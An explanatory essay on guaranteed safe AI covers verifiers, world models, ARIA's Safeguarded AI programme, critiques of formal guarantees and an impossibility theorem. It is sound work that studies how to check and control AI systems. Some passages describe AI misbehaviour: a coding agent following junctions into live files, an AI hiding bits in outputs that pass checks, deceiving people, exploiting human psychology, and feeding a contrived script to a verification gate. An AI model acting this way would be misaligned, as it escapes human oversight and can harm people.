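*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are coauthors, as is Seshia, whose earlier work set correct-by-construction AI as a goal. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

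Each part has a scale of rigour:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | No specification | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
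| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Anthropic's constitution for its classifiers fits level 2 for specifications, because it is a text in ordinary language that a black-box model interprets. A monitor's formula that contains a learned predicate such as "confidential" fits level 4. The Dutch lock supervisors have hand-written requirements, at level 3 for specifications, and a proof, at level 9 for verifiers. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The scales rank approaches by how safe they would be if they worked, so a higher level isn't always the better choice; a lock, for example, doesn't need a specification of everything people might want.

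The paper's eight examples vary just as widely. One is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust. Its specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaws, and its world model consists of conditions on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. With some work, this could become a formal specification. Another example is a medical agent with a model of the human body, whose requirement to "precisely diagnose diseases" is still only a goal.

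### Checking outputs or synthesizing the system

None of this requires synthesizing the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach agnostic about how the core system was produced. That system can be a trained network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its outputs are safe.

Suppose a neural network plans how much each power station should generate. A verifier could check every plan before the grid operator uses it. Engineers could instead try to prove that the network will never produce an unsafe plan, or replace the network with a planner synthesized from the specification. Checking single plans is usually easiest, because the verifier examines one plan instead of everything the network might produce. But each new plan needs its own check, and the operator needs a backup planner for days when the network can't find a plan that passes.

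Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why it may be better to model the world than to make the AI understandable. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, so it is easier to check that a move is legal than to understand why the program chose it. In other cases, the world is harder to model than the AI is to understand. A thermostat's rule fits on one line, but a model of how heat moves through a house does not. They accept that the better approach may differ between domains.

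Synthesis could still be useful in this arrangement, because the verifier, the monitor and the backup controller all have to be trustworthy, and they are smaller than the AI and have clearer requirements. The trained network would do the planning, and synthesized or verified components would accept or reject its plans, much as a shield does with a learning agent's actions.

### How ARIA's gatekeeper became a toolkit

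ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, the guaranteed-safe paper's first author. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", another AI that would keep agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. According to an early programme page, ARIA aimed for the kind of safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

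ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organization that would develop the machine learning for this, according to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for full proposals, and the work was to run from 2026 to the end of 2027. Shortly before applications closed, the agency cancelled the whole track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

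Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also gives a political reason for the change. The original plan was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and she judges that a timely international agreement on this has become less likely. A gatekeeper constrains an AI only if the developer uses one, but secure software helps to protect a power grid whoever built the AI that attacks it.

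The tools are meant for large groups of AI agents. They include a common language for models that mix software, physics and chance, and a database that can check proofs whenever an agent adds something. Other tools will help people review the agents' work. Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, the specifications and assumptions will increasingly be what people have to trust, so reviewers should concentrate on those.

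The new programme moves the guarantee from an AI's behaviour, which the gatekeeper was meant to cover, to the software that AI agents write. The agents themselves are still trained and unverified, like the reasoning models that write circuits for a model checker to check. Ammann assumes in the thesis that such agents can speed up formal methods without being trusted blindly, but leaves open how aligned and reliable they have to be.

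The programme starts with cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. The model for this work is DARPA's HACMS programme, whose leader, Kathleen Fisher, was then about to become ARIA's chief executive. A £20 million call from ARIA offers three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system. Funding these attacks is sensible because most of the bugs found in verified software have been outside the proofs.

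In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to potential applicants, Ammann warns that it is still hard to get the specifications and assumptions right for a real system. The letter gave a deadline of 1 July 2026, but the call now accepts proposals continuously, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October as the next cut-off. In early December, ARIA's programme page still said the successful teams would be announced "in the coming months", so there are no results yet.

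### Proofs about a model of the world

Ammann's earlier *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against its critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a simplified model of the world will never support guarantees about the world itself. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee about the onboard software but not about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

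Ammann replies that a model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. The shield for the water tank used this kind of model.

This is a good answer to the complaint that models are inexact, but it gives engineers no way to find out whether they have left something out. A simple model of a file system would not account for what the coding agent did when it followed junctions into live files. Ammann's own example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator, and she notes that the simulator has no certified error bound. For such cases she relies on a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a backup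 if they differ. This works only if the difference appears early enough to recover.

Dickson would find the proposals more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish a bound, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubts about the model can enter such a bound. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with a probability of at least

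*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With *ε* = 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The formula is sound, but *ε* can come only from measurements or judgement. Dickson is largely right on this point, because the guarantee for the real system depends on an unproven estimate.

The formula also favours short plans. Dickson objects that guarantees over short periods are the best anyone can hope for, and Ammann answers that they may be enough. In a variant of the Simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. This works only if a safe state is within reach, as it is for a lock that can stop its motors. An agent can't take back an email that someone has already read, so it may have no safe state to return to.

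Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many parameters to verify. This counts against proofs about the network itself but not against a verifier that checks only its outputs. He also argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. This second objection does apply to a verifier of outputs. He would rather have researchers analyse the threats directly.

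Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage when people can test the assumptions, as testers did with Chapar's assumption of a reliable network and as lock engineers can by trying out every sensor and motor. Writing down the assumptions in a model of the world economy would make them easier to criticize, but there would be no comparable way to test them.

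The paper also argues that good enough models must be possible, because an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a predictable world. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in its parameters in a form no verifier can use.

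Both critics single out the DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a much simpler check would be enough for viruses. A verifier would compare every protein that the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and confirm that no pair lets the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole human body, though it would block some useful gene therapies. She admits that the full system she has in mind is too hard to build with current technology. Her check would cover only viruses, while the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes toxic substances.

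A synthesizer that refuses sequences from a fixed list of pathogens is much more realistic. An engineer could specify the comparison against the list and prove it correct today, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. A text monitor with a list of banned words has the same weakness.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, Tegmark and Omohundro's verified programs would replace only some networks, and developers would still have to make the others safe. He favours using AI to write verified software where that works, which is close to what ARIA now funds.

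### A closed machine and an agent that talks to people

Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

Ammann's reply to Dickson works for a closed machine, such as a battery in a locked room. Engineers can measure how fast the battery charges, add a margin, and prove that each command keeps the charge within limits. Dickson would still ask how a buyer knows that this battery is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, but acknowledges that it requires hardware nobody has tampered with.

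A model of a power grid can predict total demand without predicting what any one person will do. Suppose each of a million homes has a 1% chance of switching on a 2-kilowatt kettle in a given minute. If the homes act independently, the kettles will need about 20 megawatts on average, and demand will differ from that by more than 1 megawatt less than once in a million minutes. At half-time in a big football match the homes stop acting independently, so the model also has to allow for surges, which grid operators can measure.

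Suppose an AI agent writes emails to an accountant who can pay invoices, and the specification forbids causing a payment to a fraudster. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to consider. If the set contains everything the accountant could do, it includes paying a fraudster after reading any email, even one that only says "good morning", so the verifier has to reject every email.

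Ammann's 2026 thesis mentions specifications that compare the risk of harm with the risk if the system had done nothing. This doesn't help here, because the set of possible human reactions also includes an accountant who pays the fraudster only after receiving a message. The designer has to remove some reactions from the set to allow any email. The proof then depends on an unprovable claim about psychology, and a capable AI might find the message that makes the claim false.

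The designer can put the requirement on the payment software instead, such as a rule that every payment needs a second person's approval. Proving that the software follows this rule is feasible and useful, but the agent could still deceive both people. There is also no obvious way to specify that the agent must not deceive anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The verifier would need a very detailed model of the world to predict which advice does harm. If the rule covered only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, checking it would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

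An AI could also hide a message in an output that passes every check. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the output is the only correct solution. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit. If 1,024 factory schedules were equally good, the AI's choice among them could convey ten bits. An email reply with two acceptable words in each of a hundred places could convey a hundred bits, and nobody can prove that an email is the only correct reply.

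Ammann's design includes keeping the AI away from people. It is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Their useful output would pass through a verifier before reaching people. Customer-service agents and coding assistants, however, have to talk to people to do their work. A permission gate can still check their tool calls, but trained classifiers or people have to monitor what they say.

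### An impossibility theorem and small components

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The theorem depends on strict definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

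The proof adapts the work of Gödel and Turing. Suppose a system A is meant to determine whether programs always finish, and assume for simplicity that A always produces an output and that its output for a given program never changes. A program G runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs "G finishes" and stops at once otherwise.

If A is safe, it can't answer "G finishes", because giving that answer would make it false. G therefore finishes. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G finishes, but A can't give that answer. A developer could build a new version of A that handles G, but the same construction would produce another program that the new version can't handle.

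The theorem does not rule out a bus arbiter or a deletion gate that is both safe and trusted, because nobody expects such a component to solve every problem that a human can. A deletion gate, for example, never has to answer a question about itself.

A general-purpose verifier is more exposed, even if it deals only with finite problems, because Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit, there is a program that people can easily prove will not stop within it, but a safe and trusted system needs almost the whole time to reach the same answer. In principle, an agent could submit such a program to a gate that analyses code, as a script that calls the gate on itself. The gate would refuse to run it, but the user would lose only that one contrived script. Model checkers already run out of time on ordinary circuits, which is a much greater practical limitation.
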